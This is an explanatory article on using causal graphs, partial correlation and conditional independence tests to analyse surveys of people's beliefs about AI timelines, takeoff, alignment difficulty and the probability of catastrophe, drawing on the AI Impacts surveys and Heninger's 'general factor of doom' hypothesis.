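# Conditional independence tests and causal discovery on one-time surveys of beliefs about AI risk

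## Why AI risk beliefs correlate, and how causal graphs state the rival explanations

Causal discovery methods use statistics to infer which variables influence which others from data collected without an experiment. They rely on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a set of other variables if, once those others are known, knowing one of the two gives no further information about the other. Given some assumptions, the conditional independences in a dataset narrow down the causal structures that could have produced it.

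People who expect powerful AI soon often also expect it to improve abruptly, resist control and end in disaster. A survey that questions each respondent only once yields cross-sectional data, which show who believes what but not which belief came first.

| Letter | Belief | A higher value means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Timelines: how soon someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what human minds can do | sooner |
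| K | Takeoff: how fast AI then moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it | faster |
| A | Alignment difficulty: how hard it is to make such a system pursue what people want | harder |
| D | Probability of catastrophe, often written "p(doom)" | more probable |

A higher value always means a more worried answer, so an analyst has to reverse timelines given in years before computing correlations. A positive correlation then means that worried answers go together. The question for D needs the most careful wording, because two respondents who both write 12% may have different events in mind. *Varieties of Doom* reports that its writer sometimes gave a p(doom) of 12% in private conversation while thinking that "doom" combined several different concepts.

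### The general factor of doom

*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) starts from a 2019 survey of climate experts by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger. Experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current mitigation were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards, because someone who believes the problem is grave and the present remedies are failing should be more willing to consider other remedies. He guessed that each expert had an overall sense of how bad things were, a "general factor of doom", and based their specific answers on it rather than considering each question separately.

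He wondered whether the same thing happens in AI alignment research, and listed nine questions on which to check:

1. How long until someone develops AGI?
2. How hard a takeoff will follow?
3. How fragile are good values, so that two similar ethical systems might differ greatly in worth?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, that is, willing to accept correction?
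6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI capabilities research?
9. How hard is it to implement and enforce that governance?

Heninger proposed testing this by asking AI safety researchers many such questions and measuring how closely all the answers correlate. He accepted that some pairs should correlate, and that people would disagree about which. For example, one person might expect the answers to fall into two groups, "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", with correlation inside each group but none between them. He thought that, with so many competing arguments, correlation across the whole list would be surprising and would point to a general factor. He said he had no good evidence that the correlations exist, only a vague impression, and he saw no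 correlation when he spot-checked a few question pairs in a survey of machine learning researchers.

His test is easier to interpret for climate than for AI. For climate, he proposed questions with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. It is hard to see why someone's opinion on one should affect their opinion on the other. The nine AI questions are much more closely related, and most of the replies objected to this.

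Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Heninger that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and that he was surprised people's views did not correlate more. In his view, short timelines raise the probability of catastrophe because they leave the world less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff raises it because it leaves less time to react and correct mistakes. He also expects timelines and takeoff speed to correlate with each other, because both depend on how much training AGI requires. If it requires more, AGI arrives later and AI development approaches it more gradually.

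One effect works against a positive correlation, because a slow takeoff speeds up research before AGI arrives and so shortens timelines for any given level of difficulty. Heninger had cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeming to hold that short timelines and fast takeoff are anti-correlated (a negative correlation between T and K in the coding above). Kokotajlo accepted the mechanism but judged it too weak to outweigh the reasons for a positive correlation.

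Other commenters argued that one view of the world can lead someone to many worried answers without any bias. Richard Korzekwa described the view that AGI is an "attractor state", which current research will fall into by default and with little warning. Someone who holds that view has reasons to expect short timelines, fast takeoff, hard alignment and hard coordination. The commenter leogao said his own answers correlate because of an underlying model, and denied that most combinations of answers to the nine questions are coherent. Heninger had suggested an exercise in a footnote: assign "doomy" or "not doomy" to each question at random and try to write a plausible future to match. If leogao is right, this will be impossible for many of the 512 combinations. Leogao's own answers were not all gloomy. He expected corrigibility and enforcing governance to be hard, but he did not expect teaching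 values to be hard, and he thought designing a good governance mechanism was relatively easy.

Korzekwa also supplied the best ammunition for Heninger's side. He listed four beliefs that tend to accompany the worried cluster and that the attractor view does not obviously produce:

- warning shots will bring no improvement in behaviour at all;
- someone will pour resources into AGI even against serious efforts at prevention;
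- narrow AI has no strategic importance;
- the cost of computing will keep falling on or near trend.

A broader belief that institutions and civilisations are as hard to align as machines could partly explain these, but he found the case for strong correlations "iffy". Kokotajlo agreed that the four should in theory correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and that someone should measure how strongly they actually correlate.

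So both camps predict correlations among T, K, A and D, and finding them doesn't show which camp is right. The camps disagree about what produces the correlations, and evidence about that has to come from which correlations remain, disappear or appear once the analyst controls for other answers.

### Three explanations

*Shared disposition.* An unmeasured trait or outlook, S, causes all four answers. S may be a gloomy temperament, the mood of a social circle, or a considered view of the world like Korzekwa's attractor view, provided no survey question captures it. One commenter on Heninger's post suggested that S could be an attachment to one favoured solution, which makes people pessimistic about all its rivals. These possibilities look alike in the statistics because each is a single unmeasured cause of many answers. Evidence for a shared disposition would therefore not establish Heninger's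 charge that people answer badly.

In *forward inference*, the respondent forms views on timelines, takeoff and alignment, then derives a probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), from them. Heninger recommends reasoning this way, by answering the specific questions independently, combining the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimating p(doom). He suspects few people do this, since it takes more work.

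In *bottom-line inference*, the respondent starts from a probability of catastrophe and answers the other questions to fit. The label comes from *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007). As the *Rationality Reading Group* summarises it, someone writes a conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper before anything else, and no argument added above it afterwards can change whether it is correct. A respondent can do this honestly, for example by taking a p(doom) from an expert she trusts and then working out what timelines and takeoff speed would make sense of it.

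Heninger writes that each climate expert has a p(doom) "or perhaps a more vague feeling of doominess", and that the specific answers mostly express it. His phrase covers both bottom-line inference, where the p(doom) comes first, and shared disposition, where the vague feeling does. A survey can record a p(doom), but it can record a vague feeling only if somebody finds a question for it. The two explanations predict different data, so an analyst has to distinguish them.

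### What an arrow means

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows stand for direct causal influence and never form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the arrows in terms of interventions. An intervention sets a variable's value by overriding its usual causes, without interfering with the rest of the system. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X by intervention would change Y if all the other variables were held at some suitable values.

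The closest equivalent to an intervention on a belief is an argument that changes that belief without directly changing any other. For example, a colleague might convince a respondent that AGI will come ten years sooner than they had expected, using an argument that bears only on timing.

- Under forward inference (T → D, K → D, A → D) her probability of catastrophe rises. Had the colleague moved her D instead, her timelines would have stayed put.
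- Under bottom-line inference (D → T, D → K, D → A) the reverse holds: moving D drags the other three along, and moving T leaves D where it was.
- Under a shared disposition (S → T, S → K, S → A, S → D) changing any one answer leaves the other three alone.

These arrows connect a respondent's beliefs, and they may differ from the arrows between events in the world. On Kokotajlo's account, training requirements cause both the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff, and the date does not cause the speed. A respondent who expects AGI soon can still infer that the requirements must be low and that takeoff will therefore be fast. The graph of her beliefs then has an arrow from T to K. Similarly, a doctor's belief about a symptom causes her belief about the disease, although the disease caused the symptom.

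### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables joined by two arrows can form a chain, a fork or a collider. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) treats these as the archetypal causal structures, and larger graphs add no new kind of connection. The counts below are invented for illustration, and each belief takes only two values.

In the **chain** T → K → D, a respondent infers takeoff speed (K) from timelines (T), and the probability of catastrophe (D) from takeoff speed alone. In a hypothetical survey of 200 respondents, half have short timelines. Of those with short timelines, 80% expect a fast takeoff, compared with 20% of the rest. Of those who expect a fast takeoff, 75% give a high D, compared with 25% of those who expect a slow one.

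| | Short timelines (100) | Long timelines (100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect fast takeoff | 80 | 20 |
| … of whom high D | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
| Expect slow takeoff | 20 | 80 |
| … of whom high D | 5 (25%) | 20 (25%) |
| High D overall | 65% | 35% |

Overall, timelines (T) and D are dependent (65% against 35%). Among people who agree about takeoff (K), timelines make no difference to D, so T and D are conditionally independent given K.

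In the **fork** T ← K → D, the respondent settles on a takeoff speed first and derives both her timelines and her p(doom) from it. Heninger mentions a possibility of this kind, that a person's general doominess comes from thinking about one specific question. T and D again correlate, here because K causes both, and the dependence again disappears among people who agree on K. Bottom-line inference is a fork with D at the centre and three prongs, T, K and A, which correlate with one another but become independent given D. A shared disposition is a fork with four prongs, but its centre is S, which the analyst cannot hold fixed.

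In a **collider**, T → D ← A, two arrows point into D, as they do under forward inference. In a hypothetical survey of 400 people, 100 hold each combination of views on timelines (short or long) and alignment (hard or easy), so T and A are independent. Of those who expect both short timelines and hard alignment, 90% give a high D, compared with 50% of those who expect exactly one and 10% of those who expect neither.

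| Share who call alignment hard | Short timelines | Long timelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| High D only | 90 of 140 (64%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Low D only | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |

Here conditioning on D creates a dependence where there was none. In this example, someone who gives a high p(doom) despite long timelines must be worried about alignment, because there is no other ground for worry. Within either group, then, short timelines go with a more relaxed view of alignment. Conditioning on a variable that D influences has a weaker version of the same effect. Support for a pause in AI development would be such a variable if it followed from D. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the general rule that conditioning on a child or grandchild of two causes makes each cause informative about the other.

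Forward inference also leaves some of the correlations unexplained. Its simplest graph is a collider, with arrows from T, K and A into D and no others, which makes T, K and A mutually independent. This explains why each of the three correlates with D, but not why they correlate with one another. To explain that, a defender of forward inference has to add to the graph, as Kokotajlo's reply does by linking timelines to takeoff.

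### Reading independences off a larger graph

The rule that extends these three cases to graphs of any size is d-separation. A path between two variables is a sequence of arrows that joins them without visiting any variable twice, whichever way the arrows point. A variable is a collider on a path when both neighbouring arrows on that path point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these conditions holds anywhere along it:

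- some variable on the path is not a collider and belongs to Z;
- some variable on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants (the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward) belongs to Z.

A set of variables Z d-separates X and Y when it blocks every path between them. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks a path, and conditioning on a collider or its descendant opens one (*An introduction to Causal Modelling*, 2025).

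In the graph T → K → D ← A, the respondent infers takeoff (K) from timelines (T), and catastrophe (D) from takeoff and alignment difficulty (A). The only path from T to A runs through K and D. Without conditioning, the collider D blocks this path, so T and A are d-separated. Conditioning on D opens the path, and conditioning on K as well closes it again, because K is a non-collider. Conditioning on D also connects K and A, but adding T does not separate them, because T is not on the path between them. An analyst who habitually "controls for everything else" will therefore find a dependence between takeoff and alignment beliefs even though neither causes the other.

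Different graphs can imply exactly the same independences. The chain T → K → D, the fork T ← K → D, and the reversed chain T ← K ← D, in which the respondent starts from p(doom) and works backwards, all make T and D independent given K and imply no other independences. The table of 200 respondents above fits all three. *Causal Inference* (2025) calls such graphs Markov equivalent and notes that conditional independences in observational data cannot distinguish them. All the graphs that share one set of independences form an equivalence class. The collider T → K ← D forms its own class because it alone makes T and D independent overall but dependent given K, so colliders are the main source of information about direction.

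Background knowledge of which variables came first can supply the missing directions. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines revisited Rodgers and Maranto's survey on why some academic psychologists publish more than others. Common sense fixed most of the directions, since publishing after graduate school cannot affect the quality of the graduate programme. With that ordering, a search algorithm recovered ten of the eleven causal connections in Rodgers and Maranto's model from the data in seconds. Beliefs about AI have no comparable ordering, because a person can form a p(doom) before or after forming a view on takeoff, and a one-time questionnaire does not record which came first.

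### Three assumptions that connect graphs to data

A causal graph by itself describes only influences. Three assumptions let an analyst derive claims about survey answers from the graph and draw conclusions about the graph from those answers.

Under the **causal Markov condition**, each variable is independent of every other variable except its descendants, given its direct causes. For T → K → D ← A, this means that A is independent of T and K, K is independent of A given T, and D is independent of T given K and A. Every other independence implied by d-separation in the graph follows from these three. The condition lets us infer an independence in the population from a missing arrow.

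**Faithfulness** is the assumption that every conditional independence in the population follows from the causal Markov condition applied to the graph. It lets us infer a missing arrow from an independence in the data. Suppose short timelines (T) raised a respondent's p(doom) (D) by one route and lowered it equally by another. T and D would then be independent even though arrows lead from one to the other. Faithfulness assumes that no such cancellation occurs. The notebook *Graphical Causal Models* describes a violation as requiring "an elaborate conspiracy" among the conditional distributions, which almost any change to them would destroy.

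**No hidden confounders**, also called causal sufficiency, is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* makes an exception for a common cause that has the same value throughout the population, because an outlook that every respondent shares to the same degree cannot explain why their answers differ. The assumption does rule out an outlook that varies from person to person and affects all four answers. An analyst who adopts it for T, K, A and D has therefore ruled out the shared disposition before looking at the answers.

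## What surveys of AI beliefs let an analyst compare

An analyst can test whether timelines (T) and the probability of catastrophe (D) are independent among people who agree about takeoff (K) only if the same respondents answered all three questions. Separate samples can't show how the beliefs are related. If half of one group expects AGI soon and half of another group gives a high p(doom), the two beliefs could always occur together, never occur together or be unrelated, and the two totals would be the same in each case.

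The largest body of such answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveyed people who had published machine learning papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round, which drew 2,778 responses from people who had published at six leading venues the year before. The questions covered all four beliefs, though not always in the form an analyst would choose. The survey's term for AGI is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

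| Belief | Closest question in 2023 | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | When will HLMI be feasible? | 1,714 |
| K | How likely is explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI? | 298 |
| K | How likely is AI vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI? | 281 |
| A | How hard is the alignment problem, compared with other problems in AI? | a subset |
| D | How likely is it that HLMI has extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction? | 2,704 |
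| D | How likely are future AI advances to cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment? | 1,321 |
| D | How likely is human inability to control AI to cause the same outcome? | 661 |
| D | How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | 655 |

The alignment question is the weakest match. It asks respondents to compare alignment with other AI problems, so someone who thinks everything in AI is hard may rate alignment as only average. Of those who answered, 57% chose "harder" or "much harder". The question about inability to control AI mentions one of the reasons for thinking alignment matters, so its answers may correlate with A partly because the two questions overlap.

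Each participant received the question about extremely bad effects and one of the three about extinction or disempowerment. No one received two of those three, so an analyst can't compute the correlations between them.

### How a split questionnaire shrinks the joint sample

A split questionnaire gives each respondent a random selection of the questions, so researchers can cover more topics without making the survey longer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. People who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average, so nearly all the missing answers come from the design rather than refusals.

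Asking each question of a random subset of respondents works well for estimating averages, because the subset is a fair sample of everyone who took part. But when two questions are assigned independently, the share of people who answer both is the product of the shares who answer each. About 62% of respondents answered the HLMI question and about 11% answered the one on explosive progress. AI Impacts made its random splits independently of one another, apart from a choice of question format discussed below, so about 62% of the 11% should have answered both, or 184 people out of 2,778.

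The other expected counts below are estimated the same way from the published totals, and the real overlaps will differ slightly. The last column gives the smallest correlation that a 5% significance test would distinguish from zero, approximated as 2/√n.

| Answers needed from the same person | Expected respondents | Detectable correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T and D (extremely bad effects) | 1,668 | 0.05 |
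| T and K | 184 | 0.15 |
| T, K and D (extremely bad effects) | 179 | 0.15 |
| T, K and D (AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment) | 87 | 0.21 |
| T, K and D (inability to control AI) | 44 | 0.30 |

So the survey is very large for the relation between timelines and catastrophe, and fairly small once takeoff comes in.

Splitting respondents by question format can halve these numbers again. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues put both halves on one scale by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, but the date with a 50% chance was still 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. An analyst who pools the halves adds a large difference to T that is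 unrelated to anyone's outlook. Keeping them apart leaves about 90 people in each half with answers on T, K and D.

Adding alignment difficulty shrinks the sample further. If AI Impacts assigned the alignment question independently of the takeoff questions, and to between 5% and 50% of respondents, then between 9 and 90 people answered on all four beliefs. If respondents received either the takeoff questions or the alignment questions but not both, nobody did. In several parts of the survey, participants did receive only one of several topics, so anyone planning a four-belief analysis should first count how many people answered both the takeoff and alignment questions. They can do this with Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing the data, introduced in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

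Small joint samples also bias the conclusion toward independence. A causal discovery algorithm usually removes the connection between two variables when it cannot distinguish their correlation from zero. With 44 respondents, it would often miss a real correlation of 0.2, and the graph would show the two beliefs as unconnected only because the sample was too small.

### Correlations from different people may not fit together

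An analyst can avoid relying on the small joint sample by computing each correlation from everyone who answered both questions in that pair. In the 2023 survey, the correlation between T and D would then use about 1,668 people, K and D about 290, and T and K about 184. Random assignment makes each estimate fair on its own, but together they can form a correlation matrix that no group of people who answered all three questions could produce.

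Here is a constructed example. Suppose one subset yields a correlation of 0.8 between T and K, another yields 0.8 between K and D, and a third yields 0.1 between T and D. If T and D both follow K that closely, they have to follow each other to some extent. The lowest correlation they can have is

r(T,D) = r(T,K) × r(K,D) − √[(1 − r(T,K)²)(1 − r(K,D)²)] = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

A value of 0.1 is therefore impossible alongside the other two. To see the contradiction another way, put all three answers on a scale with variance 1 and compute T + D − 1.5K for each person. According to the three correlations, the variance of that quantity is

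1 + 1 + 2.25 + 2(0.1) − 3(0.8) − 3(0.8) = −0.35,

and a variance cannot be negative. An analyst who carried on regardless would find a partial correlation between T and D, meaning the correlation left after removing the linear influence of K from both, of −1.5. No correlation can go below −1.

This cannot happen if the same people answer every question, and it is unlikely with three weak correlations from a few hundred people each. The risk grows with the number of questions. It also grows when some questions are near-duplicates, such as the chance of explosive progress within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, because these leave the other correlations little room to vary.

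A matrix that passes this check still has no single sample size. A test of whether T and D are independent given K would combine correlations from 1,668, 290 and 184 people. Entering 1,668 as the sample size would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Statistical methods for incomplete data can fit one consistent correlation matrix to all the answers. They can't estimate the correlation between two questions that nobody answered together unless the analyst adds an assumption. Analysts often assume that the two answers are independent given the others, but that is what a conditional independence test is supposed to check.

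### The other surveys

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The three questions on extinction or disempowerment received 1,489 answers in total. Portfolio gives no figures on takeoff speed, and its only figure on alignment is the share of researchers worried about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from round to round, so the newer data probably have similar gaps.

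Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey covered 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions. He asked how likely the future was to lose most of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to do so because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both questions concern D. He also recorded where respondents worked. On the question about intentions, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger's own employer, gave a mean of 80%, against about 28% for people who named another organisation. This gap could arise because a social circle shaped people's answers, but it could also arise because people who already expected catastrophe were more likely to join MIRI. Without answers on T, K and A, an analyst can't tell whether MIRI staff were more worried about everything or only about D.

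In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for both T and D. For timelines, they asked for the year in which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, defining AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. For catastrophe, they asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The second question covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so it measures D plus some unrelated risks. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers shared publicly.

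| Survey | Respondents | Beliefs covered | Who answered jointly | Individual answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | D, in two versions | those who answered both versions of D | Bensinger plotted them |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | T, K, A, D | random subsets | Heninger compared some pairs |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | T, K, A, D | about 179 on T, K and D | open to reanalysis |
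| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 analysed | T and D, probably K and A | probably random subsets | not in the press account |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | T, and D from all causes | 59 on T and D | 59 consented to sharing |

### What anyone has measured so far

The Summit's organisers published a correlation of −0.25 between the year of AGI and the probability of extinction or disempowerment. It becomes +0.25 when the timelines variable, T, is reversed so that a higher value means sooner. Kokotajlo predicted this direction, but he expected a heavy correlation and this one is weak. With 59 people, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.48, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly substantial. The organisers didn't ask about takeoff or alignment difficulty, so an analyst can't check whether the correlation would disappear among people who agree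 on those.

Heninger's spot check of the 2022 AI Impacts survey is the nearest thing to a second measurement. He compared three pairs of answers:

- the probability that technological progress is ten times faster two years after human-level AI, with the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing;
- the probability of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, with the probability of human-level AI within 20 years;
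- the probability of extinction through loss of control, with the probability of human-level AI within 10 years.

He wrote that the three pairs "didn't look correlated" and gave no coefficients. Two compare timelines (T) with K and one compares T with D, so he looked at two of the six possible pairings of the four beliefs, neither of which includes A.

The check also used a small sample. Only 162 people answered the 2022 question about loss of control, and about half of them would have given probabilities for HLMI by fixed dates instead of naming years. That leaves at most about 80 people for the comparison with extinction. In a sample of that size, a standard test detects only correlations of about 0.22 or more, and a person looking at a scatter plot of round percentages would do worse than the test. Heninger's impression is therefore evidence against a strong link between T and D among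 machine learning researchers, but it is compatible with a correlation as weak as the Summit's.

If larger samples confirmed that T correlates with neither K nor D, the first result would fit the simplest version of forward inference, in which respondents form their views on T and K separately. The second would not, because in that version short timelines raise p(doom). The second result would also count against a shared disposition that affects timelines, but not against one that affects only K, A and D. Heninger drew no firm conclusion. These respondents were not AI safety researchers, the group his hypothesis was about, and he couldn't tell whether they had several detailed models or "don't even have a simple model".

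The 2023 survey could answer the question about T and D much more reliably, with about 1,668 respondents compared with Heninger's 80. One published result suggests checking respondents' backgrounds first. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and AI Impacts reports that the same group gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Pooling the two groups would therefore push the correlation between T and D upwards even if the two beliefs were unrelated within each group. The researchers recorded where respondents studied, so the analyst can hold it fixed, which isn't possible with a hidden outlook.

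Changes between rounds give some indirect evidence. From 2022 to 2023, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probabilities for takeoff in the two years after HLMI stayed at 20% for explosive progress and 10% for vastly superhuman AI. The median probability that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. If most researchers derived K and D from T, one would expect a thirteen-year shift in T to change both. The results fit better with a shared disposition or bottom-line inference, since neither has an arrow from T to K or D. But the two rounds had different respondents, and events that year, including the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, may have given researchers reasons to worry less as well as reasons to expect HLMI sooner. The pattern also did not last. By December 2024 the date had moved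 to 2042 and, as Portfolio reports, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%.

Searches found no published study that applies the PC algorithm, or any similar method, to answers about these beliefs. The PC algorithm builds a causal graph from a series of conditional independence tests. The 2023 data would support a modest first attempt on timelines, takeoff and catastrophe. With about 179 people, an analyst could tell whether a moderate correlation between timelines and catastrophe remains when takeoff is held fixed, but would probably miss a weak one.

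## Partial correlation and tests of conditional independence

The direct way to hold takeoff (K) fixed is to compare only people who gave the same answer on it. But AI Impacts asked for K as a percentage, and 179 people spread over fifteen popular percentages make groups of only about twelve. Partial correlation avoids these small groups. It fits one straight line to predict timelines (T) from K and another to predict the probability of catastrophe (D) from K, then correlates the errors of the two predictions. It is fast, and most causal discovery software uses it by default for numerical data, but survey answers often violate its assumptions. Numbers in the worked examples below are made up, except where the text names a survey.

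### The formula

If we rescale each answer to have mean 0 and variance 1 across respondents, the best straight-line prediction of T from K is r(T,K) × K. With a correlation of 0.5, a respondent two standard deviations above average on K (K = 2) has a predicted T of 1. If her actual T is 1.4, her residual, the part that K does not predict, is 0.4. The partial correlation of T and D given K, written r(T,D·K), is the ordinary correlation between respondents' residuals on T and their residuals on D.

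Multiplying out the residuals shows that their covariance is r(T,D) − r(T,K) × r(K,D), and that their variances are 1 − r(T,K)² and 1 − r(K,D)². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r(T,D·K) = [r(T,D) − r(T,K) × r(K,D)] / √[(1 − r(T,K)²)(1 − r(K,D)²)].

The product in the numerator is the correlation that K alone would produce between T and D. Take the chain T → K → D with r(T,K) = r(K,D) = 0.5 and r(T,D) = 0.25:

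r(T,D·K) = (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.

Pairs joined by an arrow stay correlated. T and K have a partial correlation of 0.45 given D, and so do K and D given T.

To control for one more answer, apply the same formula to correlations that are already partial:

r(T,A·D,K) = [r(T,A·D) − r(T,K·D) × r(K,A·D)] / √[(1 − r(T,K·D)²)(1 − r(K,A·D)²)].

The graph T → K → D ← A, with a correlation of 0.5 along each arrow, shows why the choice of controls matters:

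| Pair | No controls | Controlling for D | Controlling for D and the remaining belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and A | 0 | −0.15 | 0 (adding K) |
| K and A | 0 | −0.33 | −0.30 (adding T) |

The negative values come from conditioning on the collider D. Conditioning on K as well removes only the negative value between T and A. Inverting the correlation matrix gives the partial correlation of every pair given all the other answers, and network models of attitudes start from these partial correlations.

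### How many respondents the test needs

A sample rarely gives a partial correlation of exactly zero, even when the population value is zero. The usual way to judge the difference is the Fisher z test, which Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe as the fastest such test in common use. It computes

z = √(n − |S| − 3) × |atanh r|,

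where n is the number of respondents, S is the conditioning set (the answers the analyst controls for), |S| is how many of them there are, and atanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The atanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that sampling error is about the same size everywhere. A 5% test rejects independence when z exceeds 1.96.

Among the 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, for example, the correlation between T and D was 0.25 with nothing controlled for. This gives z = √56 × 0.255 = 1.91, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

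The rule of thumb 2/√n, applied earlier to the AI Impacts samples, marks the point at which an observed correlation becomes significant. A survey needs a larger true correlation than that to find it reliably, because a true correlation right at the threshold will fall short in about half of all samples. For an 80% chance of detection, atanh r has to reach (1.96 + 0.84)/√(n − |S| − 3). With two conditioning variables, as in a test of T and D given K and A, this gives:

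| Respondents | Observed value needed for significance | True value detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 111 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 700 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The first row shows what the Summit could have detected if the organisers had also asked about takeoff and alignment. Ninety is the most optimistic estimate of how many people answered questions about all four beliefs in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Testing whether T and D are independent given K alone is easier. With the 179 people in that survey, the test would detect a true partial correlation of about 0.21 four times in five.

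The correlation between T and D at the Summit was only 0.25, and if takeoff beliefs account for part of it, less will remain after controlling for K. A test on a sample of 59 or 90 would probably not detect a partial correlation, whichever explanation is right.

The number of controls affects power much less here than the number of respondents. Averin and colleagues warn that tests lose power quickly as the conditioning set grows, which is a serious problem with dozens of variables. But with four beliefs and 59 respondents, going from no controls to two reduces the multiplier in the formula only from 7.48 to 7.35.

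### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of independence

Suppose 59 respondents give a partial correlation of 0.15 between T and D, given K and A. Then z = 1.11, well below the critical value of 1.96, and an algorithm that relies on the test would delete the link between T and D. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one.

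In most research, a significance test guards against false claims, because researchers claim an effect only after rejecting the hypothesis that there is none. In causal discovery, researchers conclude that one belief has no direct influence on another after *failing* to reject that hypothesis. A stricter significance level therefore makes the analysis less cautious, because it removes more links. At the 1% level, with 59 respondents, a link would need an observed partial correlation of 0.34 to be kept. Averin and colleagues point out that a wrongly deleted link also does further damage, because the algorithm uses its record of which controls separated each pair to work out the direction of other arrows.

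An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by keeping a link unless the data show that the partial correlation is negligible. The analyst decides in advance what counts as negligible, say anything between −0.2 and 0.2. A 5% test then deletes the link only if the 90% confidence interval fits inside those bounds. With 59 respondents and two controls, the interval is too wide to fit, since even an estimate of zero has an interval from −0.22 to 0.22. The test needs at least 71 respondents to be able to delete a link, and about 214 to have an 80% chance of doing so when the true value is zero. If the bounds are narrowed to ±0.1, this last number rises to about 856.

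Passing an equivalence test shows that a relation is weak, but the theory of causal graphs relies on exact independence. The analyst also has to justify the equivalence bounds from knowledge of the subject. Still, the test has a major advantage for these surveys: when the sample is too small, the result is inconclusive and the link stays in the graph.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the observed partial correlation is four times as probable under independence as under dependence, the Bayes factor in favour of independence is 4. Unlike a significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence *for* independence. To compute it, the analyst has to specify how large the partial correlation is likely to be under dependence. Suppose that, under dependence, atanh r has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, so that most partial correlations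 fall between −0.3 and 0.3. The 59 respondents with an estimate of 0.15 then give a Bayes factor of 1.5, which is almost no evidence either way. Even an estimate of exactly zero would give only 2.4. With 700 respondents and an estimate of 0.03, the Bayes factor is 5.9, which is moderate evidence for independence.

The Bayes factor depends heavily on that assumed distribution. Widening its standard deviation from 0.3 to 1 raises the first Bayes factor from 1.5 to 4.0, with no change in the data. The wider distribution makes partial correlations above 0.76 quite likely and an estimate near 0.15 less likely, so the Bayes factor favors independence more. Nobody who has seen the Summit's correlation of 0.25 should expect values as large as 0.76. Analysts should report the Bayes factor for several reasonable standard deviations.

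### When partial correlation gives the wrong answer

If the answers jointly follow a normal distribution, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence. Otherwise, either can hold without the other.

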